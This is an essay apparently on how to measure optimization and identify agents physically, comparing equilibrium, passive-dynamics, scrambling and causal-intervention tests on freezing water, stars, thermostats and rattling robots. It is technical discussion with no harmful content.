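1. At equilibrium, a state with energy E has probability q = e^(−E/kT) / Z, where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. So −ln q = E/kT + ln Z.
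2. Suppose that the system's actual distribution is p, with average energy U and thermodynamic entropy S. Its divergence from equilibrium is the average of ln p − ln q, which is −S/k + U/kT + ln Z.
3. Multiplying by kT gives U − TS + kT ln Z. The first two terms are the system's free energy F, and −kT ln Z is its free energy at equilibrium.

So

F − F(equilibrium) = kT D(p ‖ q),

with the divergence D in nats. Each bit of divergence is worth kT ln 2 of free energy, the same as the work in Szilard's box.

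We could therefore score a process by how much it increases a system's divergence from equilibrium, since this divergence doesn't increase in a system left alone. Water that freezes outdoors at −10 °C moves closer to equilibrium with the air, so it scores −0.14 bits per molecule.

Ice from a kitchen freezer gets a positive score. Suppose a freezer in a 20 °C kitchen turns tap water at 20 °C into ice at −18 °C. Each mole of water gives up about 8,195 joules of heat and loses 29.9 J/K of entropy, so its free energy relative to the kitchen rises by 293 × 29.9 − 8,195, or about 570 joules, which is 0.34 bits per molecule. Water freezes in both cases, and its entropy falls by a similar amount, but only the freezer has to do work against the tendency towards equilibrium.

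The score measures work rather than control. A freezer whose thermostat has broken, so its compressor never stops, scores at least as well as one that works properly. A tray of water on a block of dry ice in a warm kitchen also freezes and gets a positive score, although nothing controls it. If we count the dry ice as part of the system, the score becomes negative, because the dry ice loses more free energy than the water gains, but a freezer's score also becomes negative if we count the fuel at the power station.

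The score also depends on the choice of surroundings. A hailstone scores negatively relative to the cold cloud where it forms, but positively relative to the warm lawn where it lands.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses a related proposal by Francis Heylighen, who defines goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor but restricts it to systems far from equilibrium because, he argues, we wouldn't intuitively call a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl goal-directed. By the same standard, water freezing outdoors isn't goal-directed either. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* objects that the restriction also excludes Lenia, a simulated world whose patterns meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness but which has no obvious energy. The equilibrium baseline has the same limitation, since it doesn't apply to a chess program unless we look at the computer's electricity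 consumption instead of the game.

### Convection and passive dynamics

The equilibrium baseline is harder to apply to convection, because a fluid between a hot plate and a cold one has no single temperature at which it could reach equilibrium. We can instead compare the fluid with a uniform gas of the same energy, and the divergence is then how far the fluid's entropy falls below that gas's. In Kita's idealized gas, heating the bottom plate raises the divergence from zero, and the rolls that form can then remove most of it. The measure therefore gives a positive score to the uninteresting step, heating the plate, and a negative score to the formation of the pattern.

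The natural baseline for a driven fluid is what it does when heated and otherwise left alone. Above the critical point it forms rolls, so the rolls score zero for optimization. The motionless, conducting layer would be an artificial baseline, because above that point the slightest disturbance destroys it.

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, takes this approach with whole histories instead of final states. His baseline is the passive dynamics, meaning the probabilities of different futures if the supposed agent doesn't intervene. He considers a set of futures that are rare under the passive dynamics but still valid, which might mean physically possible, biologically viable or grammatical, depending on the subject. If their passive probability is δ and the agent raises it to P, the score is

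lift = (P − δ)/δ.

If an agent raises the probability of a future from one in a thousand to one half, its lift is 499. Passive matter has a lift of zero by definition, because its probabilities are the baseline. This excludes the tray and the convection cells, but we still need a way to recognize passive matter.

Chattopadhyay argues that a high lift requires an accurate internal model. He proves that the lift is at most (α − 1)Φ, where α is the largest factor by which the agent can multiply a future's probability, and Φ is the share of the rare, valid futures that its model correctly identifies. But he assumes that the agent doesn't raise the probability of any such futures that its model misses, and many machines do. For example, a freezer without a thermostat has no internal model, but it makes it almost certain that a mole of water will turn into ice at −18 °C. If the passive dynamics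 are those of a kitchen with the freezer unplugged, the probability of this is roughly 1 in 2 to the power of 2 × 10²³. The freezer's lift is therefore about 10 to the power of 6 × 10²², far higher than that of any demon in Chattopadhyay's examples.

He acknowledges that "poor baselines can inflate or suppress measured lift", and his estimate for human writing shows by how much. He assumes there are about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences, of which 10⁷ are of exceptionally high quality. If the passive baseline is a random interpretable sentence, an expert writer who always produces an exceptional one has a lift of 5 × 10¹⁴. If the baseline is instead a string of 100 random letters and spaces, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings, and the same writer's lift is about 10¹³⁶.

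For systems subject to random noise, there is an exact formula for how far a controller changes the probabilities of whole histories. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses it in training AI systems to act. With noise of unit strength, the divergence of the controlled process from the uncontrolled one is

D = average of ∫ ½ u² dt,

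where u is the strength of the controller's push at each moment. A constant push of 2 for one unit of time gives 2 nats, or 2.9 bits. If the controller pushes one way for half the time and then equally hard the other way, the total is still 2.9 bits, but the distribution of final positions is the same as without any push. The divergence between final distributions is never greater than the divergence between histories, and the difference can represent wasted effort. Neither of these pushes depends on where the system is, so this baseline rewards blind effort as readily as informed control.

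### One seed and 10²⁴ bits

Subtracting a default can also give enormous credit to a very small action. Suppose a sealed bottle outdoors holds 18 grams of very clean water that has cooled to −10 °C without freezing. Someone opens it and drops in a speck of ice. Within seconds, about an eighth of the water freezes, which releases enough heat to warm the rest to 0 °C. The remainder freezes as the air carries the heat away. By the time the ice is back at −10 °C, the water has lost 2.2 × 10²⁴ bits of entropy. Suppose also that without the speck of ice, the water had only a one in a thousand chance of freezing that night.

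| Comparison | Score for adding the seed (bits) |
|---|---|
| The blind maximum | 0 |
| The default chance that the water would freeze that night | 10 |
| The entropy of water that stayed liquid | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Equilibrium with the air | −8 × 10²² |

Adding a seed is a blind action that works every time, so subtracting the blind maximum leaves nothing. The equilibrium score is negative because the seed only lets the water freeze, which it already tended to do. The two scores based on a default differ so much because one measures how unlikely the freezing was and the other measures how much entropy the water lost.

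The 10 bits also depend on the deadline. If the bottle stayed in a cold store at −10 °C for ten years, with the same chance of freezing each night, it would almost certainly freeze without the seed, and the seed would score only about 0.04 bits.

The entropy comparison can also credit several things with the same reduction. Without the seed the water would have stayed liquid, but it would also have stayed liquid in warm air. If we subtract each default in turn, the seed and the cold air each get 2.2 × 10²⁴ bits, which adds up to twice what the water lost. Economists often divide such credit by averaging each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could be added. That would give the seed and the air half each, which avoids the double counting but still credits the seed, a speck of ice, with about 10²⁴ bits.

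Small pieces of information raise the same difficulty. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with an example based on a lock. In the example, if the first part of an action matches a password, the world copies the rest of the action to some target. Someone who knows the password can set as many bits of the target as the rule allows, however short the password is. The combination to a safe works the same way.

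This works only if someone has set up the world in advance. To show what that involves, dr s models the world as a string of bits that changes by reversible steps. Reversible steps can't erase anything, so the lock needs a supply of "fuel", meaning bits whose values are already known. A lock that swaps two bits when two others match uses up two bits of fuel, which can't do the same job again. In the bottle, the fuel is the free energy the water had because it hadn't yet frozen, equivalent to about 8 × 10²² bits. Freezing uses up this fuel, so a second seed has no effect once the ice has formed.

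Unlike a password, the seed can be almost any speck of ice, so whoever adds it doesn't need to observe anything. Information matters again if we add a second bottle that looks the same but contains brine too salty to freeze at −10 °C. If the person has only one seed and doesn't know which bottle is which, they will freeze the water half the time. One bit of information about which bottle holds the water lets them freeze it every time, which lowers the water's entropy by an extra 1.1 × 10²⁴ bits on average.

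The theorem in the fellowship post does not account for this leverage. If the goal is for the water to freeze, a blind choice of bottle has a loss of 1 bit and an informed choice has a loss of zero, so the person must have at least 1 bit of information. This minimum would be the same if the bottle held a thousand times as much water.

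## Whether a controller can be identified from the physics

The examples so far took the controller as given. A person holding a seed crystal counted as one because they could find out which bottle held the water, while a tray left outdoors had no controller because nothing there could find out anything. If the tray lacks a controller only because of how we divided the system into controller and controlled object, then the measures that don't count freezing as optimization also depend on that division.

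### A crystal face as a sensor

When seawater freezes, the growing ice crystals take in water molecules and leave out nearly all the salt. (Sea ice tastes salty mainly because it traps pockets of brine.) A water molecule that reaches the crystal's surface in the right position and orientation bonds strongly and tends to stay, while a badly placed molecule or a sodium ion soon leaves. One could therefore say that the surface senses what has arrived and acts on the result, like a fruit-sorting machine.

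Someone who wants to exclude the crystal can reply that its face applies the same rule to everything that arrives, keeping whatever fits. On this view, the face has only one setting and therefore no information.

But we can rewrite one rule as two settings by treating the strength of the bond as the controller and the molecule's position as the system. A strong bond holds the molecule in place and a weak one lets it go. The strength depends on how the molecule arrived, so it carries information about the molecule's initial state, and the face now counts as a sighted controller. We can do the same with the springs in the box of switches. A spring is compressed when its switch is up, and only a compressed spring pushes, so each spring carries 1 bit of information about its switch and acts on that information.

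This seems too easy, because the compression of the spring is just the position of the switch under another name. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Discovering Agents* that it should be clear how to measure and change each variable, and that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. The spring fails this standard because we can't relax it while the switch stays up. A wire from a switch to the panel meets it, because we can cut the wire or send a false signal along it without moving the switch.

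The bond in the crystal is more like the spring than the wire. To change its strength, we would have to move or replace the molecule, or alter the surface.

### Information between any two neighbours

The physics of information doesn't supply a stricter definition of a sensor. Horowitz and Esposito (2014), in *Thermodynamics with continuous information flow*, study any two coupled systems, X and Y, that never change at exactly the same moment. They split the change in mutual information into a part due to X's changes and a part due to Y's:

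dI/dt = İ(X) + İ(Y).

If X's changes increase the mutual information, they describe X as measuring Y. If X's changes decrease it, X is erasing information or using it up. The second law for X then becomes

rate of entropy change in X and its surroundings ≥ İ(X).

When X uses up information, the right-hand side is negative, so the entropy of X and its surroundings can fall.

One example is a pair of quantum dots, tiny traps for electrons. Electrons can pass through the lower dot in either direction. The upper dot responds to whether the lower one holds an electron, and this response can drive a current opposite to the electrons' normal direction. Someone who saw only the lower dot would think it was violating the second law. But if we put both dots inside one boundary, the information terms cancel, and the pair is an ordinary engine that uses up one source of energy to drive the current.

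A growing crystal can also fit this description, though the paper doesn't apply it to crystals. Suppose molecule A is fixed in the surface of a crystal and molecule B has just landed beside it. Each has two possible orientations, and all four combinations are equally likely at first. The bond is stronger by 2.2 kT when the orientations match, and B turns back and forth until it matches A with 90% probability.

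| | Before B settles (bits) | After B settles (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of A | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of B | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information between A and B | 0 | 0.53 |
| Entropy of A and B together | 2 | 1.47 |

If A and B are treated as separate systems, B has measured A and gained 0.53 bits of information about it, about as much as a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time would provide. If they are treated as a single system, no information has passed between systems, and the same 0.53 bits are entropy that the pair has lost, while its surroundings have gained 1.27 bits.

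B is the one that moves, so the arriving molecule measures the face, and the face is not the sensor. We also can't treat the whole crystal as X and the whole liquid as Y, because a molecule that joins the crystal leaves the liquid at the same moment, and the theory doesn't allow X and Y to change together.

This account distinguishes growing crystals from crystals in equilibrium. Once B has settled, it still turns occasionally, but equally often in each direction, so the information flow is zero even though the mutual information remains. However, the account doesn't distinguish growing crystals from quantum dots that act as a demon.

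Horowitz and Esposito also offer a way to tell whether two systems influence each other mainly by exchanging energy or purely through information. A rule that counted only energy-free influence as control might exclude ice, because the energy of the bond holds B in place, while still including an ideal demon, which needn't exchange any energy with the particle it observes. But the rule might also admit a crystal of hard spheres, since hard spheres crystallize without any bonds.

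### A star with no thermostat

Stars regulate their own output without any obvious sensor. If fusion speeds up, the extra energy makes the core expand. Because the star has a negative heat capacity, this expansion cools it, and fusion slows down.

This effect is strong in a uniform star whose fusion power is proportional to its density and to the fourth power of its temperature, which is roughly right for the Sun. If fusion produces surplus energy equal to 1% of the kinetic energy of the star's particles, the star settles at a temperature 1% lower and a radius 1% larger. Its density is therefore 3% lower, and its fusion power falls by about 7%. The response is also slow, since the Sun takes roughly a quarter of a million years to radiate 1% of its particles' kinetic energy.

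An engine with a centrifugal governor behaves similarly. As the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and close the valve that supplies fuel or steam. Horowitz and Esposito point out that measurement and feedback are hard to separate even here, because the governor does both continuously. Still, we can disconnect the weights from the valve and watch the engine race, whereas a star has no such linkage. In the uniform model, a star's radius determines its temperature, so the temperature is no more a separate sensor than a spring's compression is.

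Flint's distinction between an engine and the object it acts on would group the star with the tree, since neither has a separate engine. But if the criterion is self-regulation, that seems a poor reason to exclude the star. *A Matter of Time* (2026) grants that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but argues that the norms for their persistence have different origins. If we attribute agency wherever an observer can name a preferred state, the concept no longer distinguishes these cases. A thermostat gets its target from whoever sets the dial, whereas a star's output follows from its mass and composition.

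### Scrambling what a system has learned

Experiments could settle some of these disputes if a controller affects a system in a way that its other parts don't. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test looks for such an effect on the system's later entropy. They applied it informally to rocks, hurricanes and food-hiding birds. The applications to crystals, stars and thermostats below are new.

For the crystal, we can take many pairs of molecules A and B and exchange the Bs at random. At first the orientations match only half the time, but each B soon turns, and the probability that it matches its new neighbour returns to 90%. B's own entropy stays at 1 bit throughout. The crystal therefore scores zero, at least if we wait for it to settle.

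But the exchange adds 0.88 kT of energy per pair, because it breaks up good matches. Kolchinsky and Wolpert warn that scrambling can change the energy a great deal when a system and its environment interact strongly. The increase would be larger at a real crystal face than in the model, since liquid from beside one face would not fit against another and some molecules would overlap. If the surface then melted, the added energy could be the cause rather than the lost information. Their method also assumes that the boundary between system and environment stays fixed, whereas a growing crystal keeps adding molecules from its environment. They leave growing systems for later work.

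For the star, the result depends on the boundary. If we moved whole stars between similar regions of the galaxy, they would shine as before, so a star has little useful information about the space around it. But suppose we treat the core as the system and the outer layers as its environment, and some stars in the sample are gaining gas from a companion. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second version of their test for information that a system picks up as it goes along. It measures this information by transfer entropy,

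T = I(Y(t); X(t+1) | X(t)),

which is what the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state. To scramble it, they make the system respond to a typical environment, given its own state, instead of the actual one. A core would then respond in the same way whether or not gas had just landed on its star. Many of the stars would drift out of balance, so the core would probably get a positive score.

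The thermostat has the opposite problem. If the system is the thermostat, its metal and plastic last equally well whatever the room's temperature, so its information about the room doesn't help it last. If the system is the room, scrambling the thermostat's readings makes the temperature wander, but then the information is in the room's environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow for this reverse case, where the environment has information about the system. Their example is a person kept alive by the information in an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and supplies insulin.

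Later studies have applied the test to more detailed models. In *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023), some of the correlations between a simulated forager and its surroundings make no difference to its survival. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applies the second version to bacteria that follow chemical gradients, and looks for the least transfer entropy at which a bacterium does no worse than normal. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, describes proposed experiments with flow reactors and with synthetic cells that respond to chemical signals. These studies show that researchers can carry out the test, at least in simulations, but they start with an agent that someone has already chosen.

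### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues look for agents by asking whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their introductory example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the wrong side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, going right works only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also change direction if it starts slipping three-quarters of the time.

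Kenton and colleagues formalize this by giving every variable a mechanism, the rule that determines its value from its causes. The variables here are the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. An experimenter changes each mechanism in turn and sees which others change in response. In an ordinary chain of causes, where X affects Y and Y affects Z, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, so the method finds no agents. The mechanism for the mouse's choice does change in response to the other two, so the method identifies the choice as a decision.

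They discuss the thermostat directly. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat carries on switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. If its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. (They reach the same verdict about many AI systems: the trained system usually isn't an agent by this definition, but the system together with its training is.)

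The other cases also require new applications. Suppose a laser is set to melt a crystal whenever it reaches a certain size. Holding a well-placed molecule now brings the crystal closer to being melted, but the crystal's face still holds such molecules. Warming the face would change which molecules it holds, but this wouldn't count as adaptation, because the warmth acts on the face directly, not through the consequences of holding them.

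This test occurs naturally in a star like the Sun. Late in the star's life, its helium core becomes so dense that its pressure hardly depends on its temperature, so heating the core no longer makes it expand and cool. When helium fusion starts, it still speeds up as the core gets hotter, and it runs away until the core is hot enough to expand. The rule linking fusion to temperature stayed the same when its consequences changed, so the star fails the test, as a thermostat on a rewired heater does.

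| Case | Does scrambling its information have a lasting effect? | Does it adapt to changed consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal in a liquid | No | No |
| Whole star in space | No | No |
| Core of a star | Probably | No |
| Thermostat in a room | Yes, for the room | No (published) |
| Thermostat with its designers | Yes, since it includes people | Yes (published) |

Both tests exclude the crystal, but they disagree about the thermostat. It passes the scrambling test, which looks for feedback, but fails the test from Kenton and colleagues, which looks for something that could revise the feedback. If a theory requires only mutual information as the minimum for a world model, the thermostat should presumably pass. The scrambling test suits such a theory better, though the core of a star may pass it too.

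### Which boundaries to test

Both tests require the modeller to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision depends on this choice. If a model leaves out a real decision, their method instead labels the variables directly affected by that decision as decisions. In one of their examples, a detailed model of a learning system contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and they consider both accurate.

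Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest trying every division into system and environment and choosing the one with the most useful information. This might locate agents automatically. But even 100 parts can be divided in about 10³⁰ ways, and a tray of water has about 6 × 10²³ molecules. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), which applies their theory to a model of a planet, notes that the full calculation is infeasible for all but the smallest systems. Even the best division might have very little useful information, so we would also need a minimum threshold.

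*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) also treats finding an agent as an optimization problem, but it restricts the candidates to single connected physical systems whose boundaries let through only certain influences. This would rule out a collection of unrelated molecules but not necessarily a crystal, which is connected and has a selective surface.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depended on the observer's frame, it would be a property of perspective and not an objective feature of a system. This is a reason to want a definition without frames, but it doesn't show that there is one. Velocity also depends on a frame, and physicists can still measure it. The paper also requires an agent to have a sensory mechanism that links the environment to its internal states, and whether the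 crystal face has such a mechanism is in dispute.

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, take a middle position. They treat the boundary as part of the observer's description and propose, for future work, checking whether a result holds across all plausible boundaries. The thermostat would do fairly well on this check, because cutting the wire would make the temperature wander whether we count the wire as part of the thermostat, part of the heater, or neither. The supposed sensor in the crystal face appears only if we treat the strength of a bond as separate from the position of the molecule that forms it.

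Their own experiments flip one cell in a simulated world at random and check whether a cell across the boundary changes in response. If it always does, the flip has transmitted 1 bit. Because the flip is random, a common cause can't explain the two cells changing together. Passing this kind of test shows only that one thing affects another. A crystal would easily pass, since knocking one molecule disturbs its neighbours.

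LuValle and colleagues make the same point with controllers that have identical information measures but opposite results. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats a hot room and cools a cold one, is an everyday equivalent. They also prove, for a simple task with a sensor and an actuator, that successful regulation requires information. The proof assumes that the challenges are unpredictable, need different responses, and can't affect the output by another route. The lever that presses both switches down needs no information because the same response works for every starting position.

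### Matter that adapts to being shaken

Some driven systems settle into arrangements that match the forces acting on them, which makes them look more like controllers than ice does. The physicist Jeremy England calls one proposed explanation dissipative adaptation. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014) predicts that driven matter will tend to pass through organized states that are unusually good at absorbing and dissipating energy from the particular drive acting on it. This should happen even if nothing in the system can copy itself.

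Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, sets out the derivation. In simplified form:

1. Shake a system in surroundings at temperature T. The probability of any path divided by the probability of the reverse path is e^(Q/kT), where Q is the heat given off along the way.
2. Suppose that the system can go from state i to either j or k, and that all three states have the same energy. Any work W that it absorbs from the shaking must then leave as heat, so Q = W.
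3. Dividing the equation for j by the equation for k gives

P(i→j)/P(i→k) = [P(j→i)/P(k→i)] × e^((W(j) − W(k))/kT).

If every path to the same state absorbs the same work, and the return trips are equally likely when the shaking is run backwards, then a system that absorbs 3 kT more work in reaching state j than state k is about 20 times as likely to reach j. An arrangement that absorbs a lot of energy can get over barriers that would stop others, and once it has lost that energy as heat, it can't easily go back.

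The weak point is the assumption about the return trips. If returning from j is a thousand times less likely than returning from k, the system is about 50 times less likely to reach j, despite the extra work. Marsh explains that absorbing work favours a path over its own reverse, but not necessarily over other paths from the same starting point. He also cites a simulation of a toy chemical system by Kachman, Owen and England. Absorbing work helped the system to change irreversibly, but the states it ended up in were worse at absorbing work than the earlier ones.

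A later idea from some of the same researchers has better experimental support. In *Low rattling*, Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that particles in a fluid drift out of hot regions and collect in cold ones, where the random jostling is weaker. If the jostling spreads particles at a rate D that varies from place to place, their density is proportional to 1/D. They propose that a driven system behaves similarly if its motion is complicated enough to be nearly random, and so spends most of its time in the arrangements that the drive disturbs least randomly.

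They call the amount of random disturbance rattling. To measure it, they start the system in a given arrangement several times, record how it moves over a short period, and calculate the covariance matrix C of those movements. Then

R = ½ ln det C, and the long-run probability of the arrangement is proportional to e^(−γR),

where γ is a constant near 1 that depends on the system. A large but regular movement doesn't produce much rattling.

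The main experiment used small robots, each with three links 5.2 centimetres long and motors at its two hinges. A robot's arms don't touch the ground, so it can't go anywhere alone, but three robots inside a ring push one another around. Each robot repeats a fixed pattern of arm movements. The group settled into a few regular "dances", occasionally interrupted by random movement. Over 99% of the probability was in 0.1% of the possible arrangements, which makes the entropy at least 9.8 bits lower than if all arrangements were equally likely.

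The dances depended on the arm movements. Two different patterns, A and B, produced largely different sets of arrangements. When the robots switched between the patterns at random, only arrangements common to both sets survived, as Chvykov and colleagues had predicted from

1/p(A and B) ∝ 1/p(A) + 1/p(B).

By this formula, an arrangement with a probability of 0.1 under each pattern becomes about 50 times as likely as one with probabilities of 0.2 under A and 0.001 under B. Adding random arm movements made the dances break up, much as a crystal melts.

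Every robot contains a microcontroller, but its arm movements don't depend on the robots' positions. The 9.8 bits therefore come from blind control, like aligning a block by squeezing it without looking at it.

However, the group as a whole can seem to pass the adaptation test, a combination that neither team of researchers discusses. Suppose the decision is the group's arrangement, and the consequence is how much random disturbance follows from it. Changing the arm movements changes which arrangements lead to disturbance, and the group settles into different ones. It looks like an agent trying to avoid being shaken. Particles that collect wherever a fluid is coldest would pass in the same way.

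We can remove this agent by adding more detail to the model. Suppose we model each moment separately, so that the present arrangement and the arm movements determine the next arrangement by the same mechanical rules every time. No rule now changes in response to any other, so the method finds no agent. But it would also stop identifying the mouse as an agent if we modelled every molecule in the mouse's brain. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail may affect whether their method discovers agents, as it does for the robots.

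The result of scrambling depends on how long we wait. If we switched robots that had settled into a dance for pattern A to pattern B, their order would break down for a while and then return in another form. A bird in the wrong forest may starve before it can hide more food. In a perspective article, England raises the possibility that self-organizing matter can "effectively compute things about the patterns" in its environment. The dances do carry information about the pattern of arm movements, since an observer could usually tell A from B by watching the arrangement. But that information is about the drive, and the robots didn't use any information about their initial arrangement to reach the dance.

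Chvykov and colleagues say that they can construct exceptions to the theory behind the experiment, though only by fine-tuning, and that the relation may fail when differences in energy matter as much as differences in rattling. When they simulated 15 robots, only groups of three or four settled into regular motion, and only for several cycles at a time. Georgia Tech's *Rattling Physics with New Math* reports a further complaint that the principle was too vague to test broadly and that nobody was sure why it worked. Jacob Calvert and Dana Randall, researchers there, have since developed a mathematical theory to address this.

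### Whether a goal has to make a difference

In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami take up the philosophical question of what a goal adds to the physics. They propose a "participation criterion", under which it must be possible in principle to distinguish, by measurement, behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that isn't.

Froese and colleagues argue that two well-known theories fail. Rod Swenson holds that systems take whichever available path increases entropy fastest, and he identifies a system's goal with this tendency. Froese and colleagues object that this gives a convection cell the same kind of goal as an animal, and that the goal adds nothing to the thermodynamics. Terrence Deacon describes an imaginary chemical system called an autogen, in which molecules help to form one another and also produce material for a shell that assembles around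 them. Each process stops the other from running to completion, so the system keeps its ability to start again. Froese and colleagues object that ordinary chemistry explains everything the autogen does, so calling it goal-directed makes no difference to what we would measure.

As worded, the criterion is fairly easy to satisfy. A room with a working thermostat is measurably different from one where the thermostat's readings are scrambled. But Froese and colleagues also require that the difference not come from physical processes that already have a complete explanation in their own terms. An ordinary thermostat fails this stricter requirement because engineers can explain every step from the sensor to the heater. Any controller that we understood completely would fail it too. The requirement may suit a theory of conscious intentions, which is what Froese and colleagues ultimately want, but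 it isn't needed for identifying controllers.

Their own theory predicts that goals show up as extra unpredictability in an organism's body, which speeds up entropy production. They call the thermodynamic part speculative and admit that an organism's various sources of entropy are hard to separate. Extra unpredictability also has many other causes, such as a loose wire in a thermostat. They therefore also require a living system to respond to the disturbances in an end-directed way, but we still need a test for whether a response is end-directed.
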